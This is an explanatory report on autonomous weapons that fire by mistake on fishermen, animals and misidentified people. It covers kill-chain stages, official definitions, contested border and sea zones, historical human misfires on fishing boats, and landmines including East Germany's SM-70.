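# Accidental fire by autonomous weapons on fishermen, animals and misidentified personnel

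## What counts as an accidental engagement

An accidental engagement occurs when an autonomous weapon fires on a person, animal or object that the people who deployed it did not intend it to attack. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and applies force to targets without further human intervention. Some are old and simple, like the mine that explodes when a ship passes over it. Others combine a gun or missile with radar, cameras and recognition software. All of them fire on whatever their sensors and settings treat as a target. Fishermen, farmers, livestock and a force's own soldiers are therefore at risk where they share ground or water with an enemy.

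In a hypothetical case, a navy has closed a harbour to civilian traffic because it expects attacks by small, fast boats full of explosives. An automated gun on the breakwater, equipped with a radar and a thermal camera, covers the approach. Fishing boats work just outside the closed water. One night a fishing boat heading home ahead of bad weather, faster than usual, cuts across the approach, and the gun fires on it. The people aboard meant the harbour no harm, and nobody in the navy wanted their boat attacked.

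### From detection to fire

Armed forces call the sequence that leads to a shot the kill chain. According to Outlook India (2026), the Ukrainian defence ministry uses the term for everything from finding and tracking a target to choosing a means of attack and assessing the result. For the harbour, it helps to divide the chain into seven steps: detect, track, classify, identify, decide, fire and assess. A person or a machine can perform each step, and chains often combine the two.

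When the radar picks up an echo that stands out from the waves, the system records a contact, which is anything a sensor has detected but nobody has yet identified. Software then links successive echoes to form a track with a course and a speed. Errors can occur even at this early stage. If two boats pass close to each other, the software may swap their tracks and attach a suspicious boat's history to a fishing boat.

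Classifying a contact means determining what kind of thing it is, such as a small boat rather than a bird or a breaking wave. Identifying it means determining whose it is and whether it is hostile. The distinction matters in the harbour because a system can correctly classify the fishing boat as a "small fast boat" without establishing whether it is hostile. Radar and thermal cameras measure size, heat and movement, but not allegiance or intent, so a machine has to infer those or leave them undetermined.

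Diplomats have argued over whether the definition of an autonomous weapon should include the word "identify". *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the UN talks on autonomous weapons, lists the word among the most debated issues of a 2025 session, where the draft definition mentioned only weapons that "select and engage". *Target Selection by Machines*, published by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point, describes the debate as two years long. A definition that requires identification could exclude mines, because a mine doesn't identify anything in the ordinary sense.

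Next, a person or a machine decides whether to fire. An officer can consider things that no sensor on the breakwater records, such as the weather forecast or the habits of the local fleet. A machine applies a rule that somebody wrote earlier, which is to fire if the contact matches the description and lies inside the zone. Aiming and timing are often automatic even when a person has made the decision. Finally, a person or a machine assesses the result. A person who sees nets and men in the water will stop, but a gun that only checks whether the contact still matches its description may fire again.

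An autonomous weapon treats a contact as a target when it matches the target profile, a set of sensed features such as heat, shape, speed, weight or radar return. For a gun defending a harbour, the profile might be a small radar return, a warm engine, high speed and a course towards the entrance. The officers who wrote it were thinking of attack craft, but they could only specify what the sensors can measure, and a fishing boat hurrying into the harbour also matches. The gun can therefore work exactly as designed and still hit something nobody wanted to hit.

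Navies and air forces have a partial remedy in identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio challenge and coded reply that military aircraft and ships use to recognise friendly forces. A correct reply is good evidence that the contact is friendly. Silence proves very little, because enemies, friendly patrol boats with broken transponders and fishing boats, which never carry the equipment, all fail to reply. IFF therefore protects a force's own units as long as their equipment works, but it does nothing for civilians or animals. If the gun is programmed to treat silence as a sign of hostility, every fishing boat will meet that criterion.

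### Who decides to fire

The navy can run its gun in three ways. It can require an operator to approve each shot, let the gun fire by itself unless a person watching it intervenes in time (supervised operation), or leave the gun active with nobody watching. Military writers often call these human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop, though Outlook India notes that the labels are not universally agreed legal classes.

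The operator has the same screen and much the same buttons whether a gun needs approval to fire or is only supervised. But if the operator does nothing, because of doubt, distraction or lack of time, a supervised gun fires and one that needs approval does not.

The same weapon can also operate under more than one arrangement. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* criticises the official US categories because many existing weapons fit more than one, depending on the mode in which they operate. It gives the example of the C-RAM, a system that defends against incoming rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. An investigator therefore needs to know which mode the crew had selected as well as which weapon was involved in the accident.

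A machine can contribute to a mistaken attack even when a person must approve it. Suppose a decision-support system marks a fishing boat as hostile on the operator's screen, and the operator fires because of that mark. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) treats such systems separately from autonomous weapons because the two raise different problems. One common worry about decision support is automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated recommendation more than it deserves.

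Fishermen can be killed by mistake in three ways: a machine fires without a human decision, a person fires relying on a machine's display, or a sailor aiming a gun by hand misjudges a shape in the dark. Only the first is fire by an autonomous weapon. Accounts of accidents often combine all three, which makes autonomous weapons look worse than the record supports, or human control look better.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues for treating the kill chain as a weapon system in its own right instead of drawing the line at the trigger. This has some merit, because an operator with seconds to act and only one coloured symbol to go on contributes little to the decision. But if every kill chain that contains software counts as an autonomous weapon, the term no longer indicates who made the choice, which is what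 accident investigators most need to know.

### How official definitions draw the line

The definition at the start of this section follows that of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva-based guardian of the laws of war. According to Outlook India, the ICRC also explains that the weapons' sensors detect characteristics such as heat, movement, shape or speed, which the system compares with a target profile. The person who activates the weapon may not know which object it will strike, or when.

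The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), uses nearly the same words. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Supervised weapons count too, because they can fire without an operator's command even if the operator can override them. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, but no new text seems to have come out by early December.

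The Department of Defense distinguishes autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A particular flotilla counts as a specific group, but a type of vessel does not. If the harbour operator marks one contact on the screen and the gun then tracks it and fires, the gun is semi-autonomous. If the operator tells it to fire on small fast boats, it is autonomous, even though a person wrote the description. Sari (2026), in a working paper on target selection, points out that the Department defines an operator as a person, so a human must make the assessment it reserves to the operator.

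Government experts meeting under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) took the view that a weapon can still count as autonomous when a human operator sets the target's parameters in advance, according to their *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025). In 2026 the group settled on a definition covering lethal systems that can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life" without the operator's intervention. The definition is not yet binding. Turkey joined the consensus but recorded that it reads the wording as descriptive, according to a United Nations transcript. In November 2026 the CCW's review conference gave states two years to develop an instrument but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, Anews reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

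In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) call the position shared by the ICRC and the United States the "standard view", which they consider too broad. It covers missile interceptors, missiles that home on radar emissions, and even landmines, all of which have existed for decades. They also find the UN wording too broad, since a system that only shoots down missiles can kill people when the debris falls on a town. This breadth may be unhelpful in a debate about new rules, but it is useful for studying accidents because the older weapons have a longer record than the new ones.

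The US Department of Defense calls the accident itself an "unintended engagement", meaning the use of force against persons or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. The term includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Accidental engagement is narrower in that it excludes such collateral damage. If a gun correctly identifies and fires on an attack craft, and the explosion kills an unacceptable number of people on a nearby quay, the Department would call that an unintended engagement, but it is not an accidental one because the gun fired on its intended target. Accidental engagement is broader in that it covers mines, which the Department excludes from the directive. A fishing boat that strikes a naval mine laid against warships is a clear case of accidental engagement.

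### The same boat, six causes

Suppose now that the fishing boat is hit in every version of the story, and that only the cause changes.

| Cause | What happens off the harbour | Accidental engagement? | Where prevention starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misidentification | The software takes the fishing boat for an attack craft | Yes | Sensors, recognition software, choice of place |
| Mechanical malfunction | A faulty circuit fires the gun while it points at the boat | Yes | Maintenance, safety interlocks, blocked arcs of fire |
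| Correct target missed | Shots at a real attack craft fly past it and strike the boat behind | No | Accuracy, ammunition, a check of what lies beyond the target |
| Foreseen incidental harm | The commander sees the boat beside an attack craft and accepts the risk to it | No | Judgement of proportion, a smaller weapon, waiting |
| Enemy deception | The enemy sends false signals that give the boat the signature of an attack craft | Yes | Resistance to spoofing, a second sensor of another kind |
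| Deliberate attack on civilians | The commander sets the gun to fire on fishing boats, to drive them away | No | Law, discipline, prosecution |

This report covers the causes marked "yes" and discusses the others only for comparison. The Department of Defense instead groups malfunctions, human error, coding errors, jamming, spoofing, decoys and unanticipated situations under one definition of "failure". It asks developers to reduce the resulting unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission. This does not mean the lowest possible risk, the Department adds, which a weapon could reach by never firing. A single list makes sense for a department that wants somebody to answer for every kind of failure. It is less useful to an engineer because different causes need different fixes, and a better camera will not repair a faulty firing circuit.

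Some accidents happen without any recognition error. A mine triggered by the pressure of a passing hull works correctly when a trawler sets it off. The harbour gun also works correctly when it detects a fishing boat, if its target profile is simply "anything afloat in the closed zone". The fault in both cases is a profile broader than intended, so better sensors would not prevent the accident. The remedy is to narrow the profile or move the weapon.

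An attacker may also disguise an attack craft as a fishing boat to get past the gun. This is a missed attack rather than an accidental engagement, but it can lead to one. The navy would naturally respond by widening the target profile to include disguised boats, and the wider profile will also include real fishermen.

The line between accidental engagement and deliberate attack is the least clear. A commander might know that fishermen stray into the closed water and set the gun to fire on everything there, while preferring that no fisherman gets hurt. If the gun then fires on a fisherman, the engagement counts as accidental because the commander did not intend the gun to attack fishermen. The commander may still be to blame, and a court might well find the decision reckless.

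A strike can involve autonomous targeting without being an accident. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. Outlook India, relying on an investigation by The New York Times, reports that operators directed the drone to the station and that onboard software then appears to have selected the exact target, probably propane tanks. The evidence comes from recovered wreckage and from Ukrainian officials and specialists, and Russia has not publicly confirmed the account. If it is right, the software made the final selection after people had chosen the petrol station, and nothing in the report suggests that the drone hit something they had wished to spare. Investigators cannot determine from the wreckage whether the operators meant to kill civilians or accepted those deaths as a consequence of burning fuel.

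## Places where being present does not mean being hostile

An ambiguous zone is an area where both hostile and legitimate contacts occur, so presence alone does not show hostility. The approach to the imagined harbour is one, because fishermen cross it and attackers may use it. Border strips, coastal waters and narrow straits are common real examples. Commanders may understandably want automatic weapons in these places, because guarding a long border or a busy strait takes many people, and an attack may leave them only seconds to respond.

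### Borders, coasts and straits

The armistice of 1953 created the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea, a strip about 4 kilometres wide and 250 kilometres long. Both armies watch it for infiltrators, but people from Daeseong-dong, the only civilian village in the southern half, also grow rice there under military escort. South of the strip is the civilian control area, where farmers show permits at army checkpoints to reach their rice and ginseng fields. Wild boar and water deer live in both areas. A warm shape moving near the fence at dawn could therefore be an infiltrator, a patrol, a farmer or a deer.

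Even enemy soldiers may mean no harm. In June 2024 a group of North Korean soldiers, some carrying tools, crossed the line down the middle of the Demilitarized Zone between the two Koreas. South Korean troops fired warning shots and the soldiers went back. The South's military thought they had lost their way in thick vegetation.

Israel has installed sentry guns along the edge of Gaza, as South Korea has on its border with the North. For years, farmland ran close to the Gaza fence. Farmers, shepherds and people looking for scrap metal used it, and so did militants laying explosives. Israel barred Palestinians from a strip on their side of the fence, but its width varied. Leaflets in 2009 gave it as 300 metres, while soldiers sometimes fired at people much farther away. The ceasefire of October 2025 added another boundary, the Yellow Line, around the area that Israeli forces kept. At first,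 concrete blocks marked only parts of it, so a family walking home could cross it without knowing.

The sea has no fences. The UN Command drew the Northern Limit Line west of Korea in 1953, but North Korea rejects it and claims water south of it. South Korean crab boats, North Korean boats and Chinese boats fish nearby, and the two Korean navies fought there in 1999 and 2002. The Oslo agreements of the 1990s allowed Gaza's fishermen to fish up to 20 nautical miles from shore. In practice, Israel set the limit between 3 and 15 nautical miles, changed it repeatedly, and closed the sea after the Hamas attack of October 2023.

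The southern entrance to the Red Sea is only about 30 kilometres wide, so ships cannot easily avoid fishing boats there. From late 2023, Houthi forces in Yemen attacked merchant ships in the area with missiles, drones and explosive boats. Yemeni and Eritrean fishermen work the same sea, and smugglers carry tens of thousands of migrants a year across it in small, crowded boats.

In the Strait of Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, tankers, fishing boats, trading dhows and smugglers' speedboats share a similarly narrow space with the speedboats of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Montgomery (2019), who watched the Guard's boats from the bridge of a US aircraft carrier, recalls in *Trust in the Machine* that they commonly harassed American ships and steered threatening courses towards them. The Americans' rule in those years was "disciplined restraint". The boats belonged to a hostile force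 and behaved in a hostile way, but they were usually not attacking.

Montgomery, a US Navy commander, nonetheless argues that such ambiguity is a reason to trust machines more, because people misjudge ambiguous situations more often than clear ones and modern missiles may leave no time for anyone to approve a shot. The paper opens with an imagined destroyer that sinks because its crew had set its defences to wait for permission. The argument is persuasive for supersonic missiles, since few harmless things look like them. It is much weaker for small boats, because they usually allow more time for a decision and hostile ones look like many harmless ones.

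### Why fishing boats look like threats

A missing Automatic Identification System (AIS) signal, like a missing IFF reply, is very weak evidence that a vessel is hostile. AIS transmitters broadcast a ship's identity, position, course and speed to anyone nearby with a receiver. International rules require them on ships of 300 gross tonnage or more that make international voyages, which leaves out most fishing boats. The European Union also requires them on fishing vessels longer than 15 metres, but many countries have no such rule. Some skippers who carry AIS switch it off to hide a good fishing ground.

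A fishing boat may also carry a tracker whose signal nearby warships do not receive. Common Dreams' *Rights Group Demands US Investigation Into Reported Bombing of Ecuadorian Fishing Boat* reports that Amnesty International used vessel monitoring system data to reconstruct the last voyage of the Fiorella, an Ecuadorian boat that disappeared in January 2026. That data would not have helped a stranger watching on radar to identify the boat.

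Unlike a cargo ship, which mostly holds a steady course, a fishing boat stops to haul in its gear, turns to follow the fish and then may run for home at full speed while the catch is fresh. Crews sometimes steer straight at a larger vessel to warn it away from their nets. Many work at night, either with bright lights to attract fish or with few lights. Boats gather where the fish are, so a dozen may converge on one spot for no military reason.

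Fishermen's equipment can also make them look hostile. On the morning it disappeared, the Fiorella sent out two skiffs with baited hooks, Common Dreams reports. From a distance, small boats leaving a larger one can look like the start of a raid. A crew dropping buoys, traps or weighted lines overboard can look as if it is laying mines.

Suspicion of fishing boats is sometimes justified. In June 2024, a Houthi explosive boat that looked like a small fishing boat struck the bulk carrier Tutor in the Red Sea. In the 1982 Falklands War, British aircraft attacked the Argentine trawler Narwal inside an exclusion zone, an area that a navy at war warns others to avoid. The trawler had been gathering intelligence on the British fleet, and the British afterwards found an Argentine naval officer on board. If a navy decided never to suspect fishing boats, more attackers would soon use them.

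### Does closing a zone make automatic fire safe?

A commander who cannot tell fishermen from attackers can try to remove the fishermen. The navy closes the water, tells everyone, and sets the gun to fire on whatever is inside. The gun then only has to detect things, which is much easier than identifying them. The case for the safety of this arrangement goes as follows:

1. The authorities gave notice that the zone was closed.
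2. Everyone who might enter received the notice and understood it.
3. People without a hostile purpose are able to stay out.
4. Therefore, whoever enters is hostile.

Closing a zone keeps many people away, which will prevent some accidents. But the argument holds only if nobody innocent remains, and that requires far more than a drop in traffic.

Notice of a restricted area has to be current and clear. A Gazan fisherman who knew last month's fishing limit could break this month's without intending to. North and South Korea give contradictory notice near the Northern Limit Line, so a crab boat that obeys the South Korean chart may be trespassing according to the North Korean one. The boundary on a map also has to match the one soldiers enforce, and along the Gaza fence it often did not.

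Animals cannot understand a notice, and even a clear one may never reach the people who need it. After an American supply ship fired on a fishing boat off Dubai in 2012, the UAE's transport authority worked with the US Fifth Fleet to distribute flyers telling crews to keep clear of naval vessels and to heed lasers, flares and warning shots. According to The National's *US Navy sailors used appropriate force in shooting off Dubai*, the flyers came in Arabic, Urdu, Tamil, Hindi and Malayalam. The need for five languages suggests how easily an English radio warning could fail. The flyers were a sensible measure, but they cannot reach a crew already at sea, and the Fiorella lost its internet connection soon after leaving port.

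The claim that legitimate people can stay out is probably the weakest. A law-abiding crew whose engine fails can drift into closed water. In 2025 South Korea sent home six North Koreans whose boats had drifted across the maritime boundary that spring. In September 2020 North Korean soldiers shot a South Korean fisheries official they found floating in North Korean waters. South Korean officials have disagreed about whether he was trying to defect, but he would not have been an attacker in either case.

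Others could not follow advice to avoid dangerous water without severe hardship. Some Gazan fishermen kept going out after Israel closed the sea because they and their neighbours were short of food. On Ecuador's coast, drug cartels want fishermen for their navigation skills. NDTV's *Given Up Fishing*, which carries a Reuters investigation, describes the fishermen's choice between smuggling for more than a year's legal income and facing extortion, threats and violence. They also fear US airstrikes offshore. A fisherman who survived an attack in March 2026 told Reuters that he might never go back to sea.

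A migrant crosses a border strip to reach the other side, and a deserter who wants to surrender has to approach the enemy. In October 2012 a North Korean soldier got past the fences on the southern side and knocked on the door of a South Korean barracks to give himself up. A gun set to fire on anyone crossing would have shot him.

The conclusion also does not follow from the premises, because someone can know that a zone is closed, have every opportunity to avoid it and still enter without wishing to attack anybody. Poachers, smugglers, protesters and scrap metal collectors all do this.

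If a gun meant to stop attack craft kills a poacher in a closed zone, that is an accidental engagement. Defenders of closed zones could argue that people who enter them accept the risk. This is a reasonable point about blame, but it does not show that automatic fire is safe, and declaring a zone does not by itself remove a civilian's legal protection.

The argument that being present means being hostile comes closest to working where nobody lives or earns a living and a physical barrier stops people from straying in. The space between two fences around an ammunition depot might qualify. Coastal water has no such barrier, and many people depend on it.

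### When people fired on fishing boats

Human crews have also fired on fishing boats by mistake, and their errors are a baseline for judging machines. None of the cases discussed here involved automated fire. They can show how people make these mistakes but not how often, because nobody counted the boats that equally nervous crews let pass.

On the night of 21 October 1904, Russian warships on their way to fight Japan fired on British trawlers near the Dogger Bank, a fishing ground in the North Sea. The U.S. State Department's *Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States* (1905) contains the report of the international commission that investigated. Admiral Rojdestvensky, who commanded the fleet, had received repeated warnings of torpedo-boat attacks and had no way to verify them. That evening the Kamchatka, a transport ship that had fallen behind with engine trouble, fired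 on a Swedish vessel and other unknown ships. It then reported by wireless that torpedo boats were attacking it "on all sides". The admiral calculated that these boats could reach him at about one in the morning and told his crews to redouble their vigilance.

At about that hour his division came upon some thirty trawlers from Hull. British witnesses agreed that the trawlers were properly lit. The fishing fleet's leader fired a green rocket, a routine signal for which way to trawl, which put the Russians on their guard. Lookouts then saw an unlit vessel more than 3 kilometres away that seemed to be heading for them. When a searchlight lit it up, they thought they recognised a torpedo boat, and the admiral ordered his ships to fire. A searchlight soon showed that another vessel was a trawler, and he signalled to his ships not to fire on trawlers. But they kept shooting at other suspicious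 shapes, and the firing lasted ten to twelve minutes in all. They killed two fishermen, wounded six and sank a trawler. They also hit one of their own cruisers, the Aurora.

Most commissioners concluded that there had been no torpedo boats nearby and that opening fire was "not justifiable". The Russian commissioner dissented, convinced that suspicious vessels had approached with hostile intent. The admiral's standing orders allowed the officer of the watch to fire on his own initiative if an evident and imminent attack came from ahead, and the majority considered this reasonable for wartime. The commissioners agreed unanimously that the admiral had done all he could to protect trawlers once he recognised them. But his crews were expecting torpedo boats and believed they saw them. The commissioners suspected that the first target might have been the Aurora.

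Another Russian division had already met the same trawlers. Its commander, Admiral Fölkersam, turned a searchlight on the nearest boats, saw that they were harmless and sailed on. The equipment of 1904 was therefore good enough to identify the boats, at least at close range. But a closer look is not always safe when an approaching boat might be carrying explosives.

On 16 July 2012, a 15-metre fishing boat approached USNS Rappahannock, a US Navy refuelling ship, about 16 kilometres off Dubai. The boat was travelling at more than 28 knots, according to the Navy investigation described in the Star-Advertiser's *U.S. Navy clears sailors in deadly Dubai shooting* (2013). Those aboard the ship feared an attack like the one on the USS Cole in 2000, when a boat-borne bomb killed 17 American sailors. The ship's security team used a warning laser and fired tracer rounds as warning shots. The boat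 came within an estimated 23 metres, and a gunner opened fire with a heavy machine gun moments before the order to fire. He killed one Indian fisherman and wounded three others.

The investigation found that the gunner had acted within the rules of engagement. The National reports that the boat's speed, apparent collision course and failure to respond to warnings had led the team to reasonably judge that it was an imminent threat. The encounter lasted less than two minutes, which left little time to check that judgment. A boat travelling at 28 knots covers about 1.7 kilometres in two minutes.

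The fishermen disputed the Navy's account and insisted that nobody had warned them. One survivor, G. Murugan, told The Hindu that the shooting was unprovoked, lasted five minutes and gave the crew no time to show they were innocent. Firstpost's *Dubai Police says boat posed no threat to US Navy vessel* (2012) reports that Dubai police initially found the boat was on a set course and posed no danger. Their chief called the shooting a clear misjudgement. The Navy investigated without help from the UAE. Both sides may be partly right about the warnings, because sailors can fire tracers and flash a laser at people who do not notice or understand these signals.

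The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy releases image of the small motor vessel fired upon* (2012) compares the U.S. Navy shooting to one off southern India five months earlier. There, two Italian Navy riflemen fired what the outlet describes as three sets of warning shots at a boat, allegedly killing two Indian fishermen.

The largest recent set of disputed cases comes from the US campaign against alleged drug boats in the Caribbean and eastern Pacific, which began in September 2025. By 1 December 2026, American strikes had killed at least 249 people and destroyed at least 81 vessels, according to *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels* (Rios, Schmitz and Stiles, 2026). President Trump says the US is in an armed conflict with the cartels, and his administration calls the dead "narco-terrorists".

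US Southern Command, which directs the strikes, said that a boat it attacked on 30 November was travelling along known trafficking routes and that intelligence had confirmed its involvement. NDTV Profit's *US Strikes 'Narco-Trafficking' Vessel In Caribbean, Six Killed* (2026) notes that the command did not release that evidence or identify the six people it killed. Fishing boats may use the same waters, so the route alone proves little, and the official case depends on intelligence that outsiders cannot check.

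In Venezuelan coastal villages, relatives and residents told reporters for the Associated Press' *Trump accused boat crews of being narco-terrorists* that men killed in US boat strikes had been running drugs but were not narco-terrorists or gang leaders. Most of the nine men the agency profiled were on their first or second trip. The nine included labourers, a fisherman, a motorcycle taxi driver and a local crime boss. The military seems to have been right about the cargo in these cases, but whether the men were narco-terrorists is disputed. The fisherman was not necessarily fishing when he was killed. A later investigation named 13 more of the dead. The Guardian's *13 men killed by US military boat strikes identified* adds that it is unclear whether the United States had identified any of its victims, 194 at the time, before attacking them.

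It is unclear who attacked three Ecuadorian fishing boats. Crew members of La Negra Francisca Duarte II say that drones struck their boat on 17 March 2026 as they returned with 3 tons of fish. They told the Los Angeles Times that armed men on a US vessel then held them prisoner (*The mystery of the sunken Ecuadorean fishing boats*, 2026). The crew of the Don Maca described a similar attack nine days later. At least four crew members were seriously injured in the two attacks, according to Human Rights Watch's *Ecuador abuses proliferate as security cooperation deepens* (2026). All 36 people aboard the two boats survived.

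In November the crew of the Francisca sued the US government, claiming that American forces had mistaken them for smugglers and attacked their boat. WLRN's *Fishermen from Ecuador sue Trump administration over boat strike* (2026) reports that, according to the lawsuit, Ecuadorian authorities had inspected the boat for three hours and cleared it just before the attack. The White House replied that all its boat strikes had been against "designated narcoterrorists". The Pentagon has denied any part in the attack, which is not among the strikes the United States acknowledges, according to Rios, in *Ecuadorian fishermen sue US over mysterious boat strike*. Three security experts nonetheless told Reuters that the United States was almost certainly responsible for the attacks on both boats, and The Washington Post attributed them to a covert CIA programme, NDTV reports.

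The Fiorella's case is less clear because eight of its ten crew members are still missing, and nobody has publicly established what happened to the boat. The two survivors were away in a skiff when they saw smoke rising from the direction of the main boat. They drifted until another fishing boat rescued them on 22 January, according to Amnesty International's *The role of the United States in the attack*. The captain had written to his family that aircraft and patrol boats had been watching him for days. If those watchers attacked the Fiorella, lack of time cannot explain the decision to attack, though it might in the case off Dubai.

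In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general announced a review of whether the military followed its established targeting process in the acknowledged strikes. The review does not cover whether the strikes were legal, according to CBS News' *U.S. strike on alleged drug boat kills 2, leaves 6 survivors*.

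## Weapons that fire on whatever trips them

A mine fires without any judgement about its target, whereas the crews who fired on fishing boats at the Dogger Bank and off Dubai judged what they saw, however poorly. It has the simplest kind of target profile, in which weight, contact or presence counts as hostility. ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), an annual survey by the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions, notes that a mine cannot be aimed at a specific person, so it may hit whoever triggers it, whether a child or a soldier. Armies and navies used mines widely in both world wars, and no other autonomous weapon has such a long record of accidents.

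### How mines work

A typical buried antipersonnel mine has a pressure plate on top of an explosive charge. A footstep pushes the plate down until it releases a spring-loaded striker, which hits the detonator. For many models a load of 5 to 15 kilograms is enough, so a small child can set one off. Anti-vehicle mines work in much the same way but usually need well over 100 kilograms, so most people on foot won't set one off, but a farmer on a tractor can.

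The mine's target profile consists only of the load on its plate. An army can choose a stiffer plate to spare lighter victims, but a soldier and a farmer weigh about the same. In the Falkland Islands, penguins bred for decades in minefields left from the 1982 war because they were generally too light to detonate the mines, but sheep and cattle were heavy enough to set them off.

A tripwire lets a mine cover more ground. The wire runs from the fuze to a stake or tree, often at shin height. In the most common design, pulling the wire draws out a pin and frees the striker. Other fuzes fire when the wire goes slack, so cutting it also sets off the mine. Both types respond to a change in tension, which a boot, a deer or a falling branch can cause.

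The older kind of sea mine floats below the surface on a cable and explodes only when something touches it. Soft metal horns, each containing a glass tube of acid, stick out of its casing. When a hull bends a horn, the glass breaks and the acid activates a small battery that fires the charge.

Influence mines fire without contact. They usually lie on the seabed in shallow water and detect the distortion of the Earth's magnetic field by a passing ship's steel, the noise of its engine and propeller, or the drop in water pressure under its moving hull. A simple mine fires when one of these readings crosses a threshold. A more advanced one may require several readings in a certain order and within a set time, which makes it harder for minesweepers to trigger with imitation signals. Navies can also adjust the thresholds so that small vessels don't set the mine off.

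This target profile is more detailed than weight, and a small wooden boat may well not set off the mine. But the profile reflects a vessel's size and construction rather than its allegiance, and a steel trawler can resemble a small warship in its magnetism and noise. Many influence mines also have a ship counter, which lets a set number of vessels pass before the mine fires. Navies use it to defeat minesweeping, but it also means that a skipper can't be sure a fishing ground is safe even after crossing it five times without incident.

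Storms and worn cables can also set moored mines adrift, and even a navy that honestly warns fishermen about its minefield cannot tell them where a drifting mine will be. In February 2020 a mine in the southern Red Sea killed three Egyptian fishermen, according to the Saudi-led coalition fighting in Yemen, which blamed the Houthis. In March 2022, a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, fishermen spotted a mine drifting near the Bosphorus. Turkish navy divers disabled it, and Turkey temporarily banned night fishing along part of its Black Sea coast.

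### The toll on land

Landmines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. About 84 per cent were civilians, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), which summarises the latest Landmine Monitor. That share covers only casualties whose status the researchers could establish, according to The Insider's *Число жертв мин достигло максимума в мире за пять лет* (2026), which breaks the total down into 1,955 people killed, 4,930 injured and 44 whose fate is unknown. Landmine Monitor (2025) counted 6,279 casualties for 2024, 90 per cent of them civilians.

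Half of the civilian victims in 2025 whose ages were known were children. Some were playing outdoors, and others were with relatives working in fields or tending livestock, according to Arab News' *Children made up half of civilian mine casualties in 2025, report says* (2026). Improvised mines that victims set off by pressure or by disturbing a tripwire killed or injured 1,530 people, more than any other type of device. For 2024, *2025 landmine monitor out now* (2025), from the mine-clearance charity MAG, lists farmers, herders and people who collect natural resources among the most exposed. Economic pressure drove them onto contaminated land.

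The 84 per cent is better evidence of who walks over the ground once the soldiers have left than of how often mines hit the wrong victim. In Syria, casualties rose by more than half to 1,602 as people returned home after the fall of the Assad government. The 84 per cent is not an error rate for mines, because its total includes casualties from unexploded shells and bombs, which are not autonomous weapons, and because some of the people who lay mines mean to hurt civilians. Armies at war also tend to hide their own losses, which would make the civilian share look too high.

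A mine's target profile stays the same while the population around it changes. Ten years after a minefield is laid against an advancing army, the only people crossing it may be farmers, who will set off the mines as easily as soldiers would. An automated gun, by contrast, needs power, ammunition and maintenance, so it is unlikely to keep working for decades after a war.

Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have nonetheless left the treaty that bans antipersonnel mines, citing the threat from Russia. Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines, and its officials have raised the prospect of laying them along the country's borders, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Finland plans to begin producing a million in 2028. A careful army can map its minefields, fence them and clear them afterwards, which would prevent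 many accidents but would not make the mines any more selective.

The Monitor counts human casualties, so harm to animals is known mostly from single cases. Motala, a Thai working elephant, lost a foot to a mine near the Myanmar border in 1999. Mosha, a seven-month-old calf, lost part of a leg in the same region. Both later received artificial legs at an elephant hospital in northern Thailand. Their owners noticed the injuries and fetched help, but a wild elephant or bear that steps on a mine in a forest will usually die without anyone recording it. Minefields can also benefit animals that don't set them off by keeping people out, as they did for the Falklands penguins.

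### The SM-70 on the inner German border

East Germany used tripwires to stop its own citizens from leaving. Border troops mounted the SM-70, a cone-shaped mine, on the fence so that it sprayed the East German side, where people trying to escape would approach. Enough pressure on a wire closed an electrical circuit, and the mine fired horizontally along the border, according to METIS's *SM-70*, an entry in a commercial munitions database. About 110 grams of TNT threw some 80 steel cubes, which could kill at 25 metres. The Germans called it a self-firing device, and many people in the West wrongly imagined a gun that could find and follow a target.

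*Völkerrecht und DDR-Grenzregime*, by Seewald, recounts that troops began installing the SM-70 in 1970 and that their commander ordered a trial from January 1971. An East German analysis ten years later called it the most effective barrier in peacetime conditions. By 1983 there were some 60,000, according to Chronik der Mauer, an online history of the Berlin Wall. They covered roughly 440 kilometres of the border, mostly in the countryside.

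Much of what touched the wires was harmless. Birds landed on them and set off so many mines that the border troops strung a dummy wire above the live one for the birds to perch on. This helped only somewhat, because the mines still fired on anything that moved the live wire, including deer, strong winds, snow, ice and falling branches. An East German who found a deer torn apart by an SM-70 said that the ground around it looked as if somebody had gone over it with a rake.

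Hertle and Sälter's *Die Todesopfer an Mauer und Grenze* gives the Berlin prosecutors' count of 33 people killed, which combines deaths from buried mines and SM-70s. Mines on the border also injured 253 people, of whom 152 were civilians, mainly people trying to escape, and 101 were East German border soldiers.

The deaths of people who were escaping were not accidental engagements, because the border troops had installed the mines to stop them. The mines were not meant to hit soldiers, but soldiers made up 40 per cent of the wounded. Some may have been laying or repairing mines, and others may have been escaping themselves, so the figure doesn't show how often patrols walked into their own weapons. But it suggests that a force can suffer badly from automatic weapons even when it knows exactly where they are.

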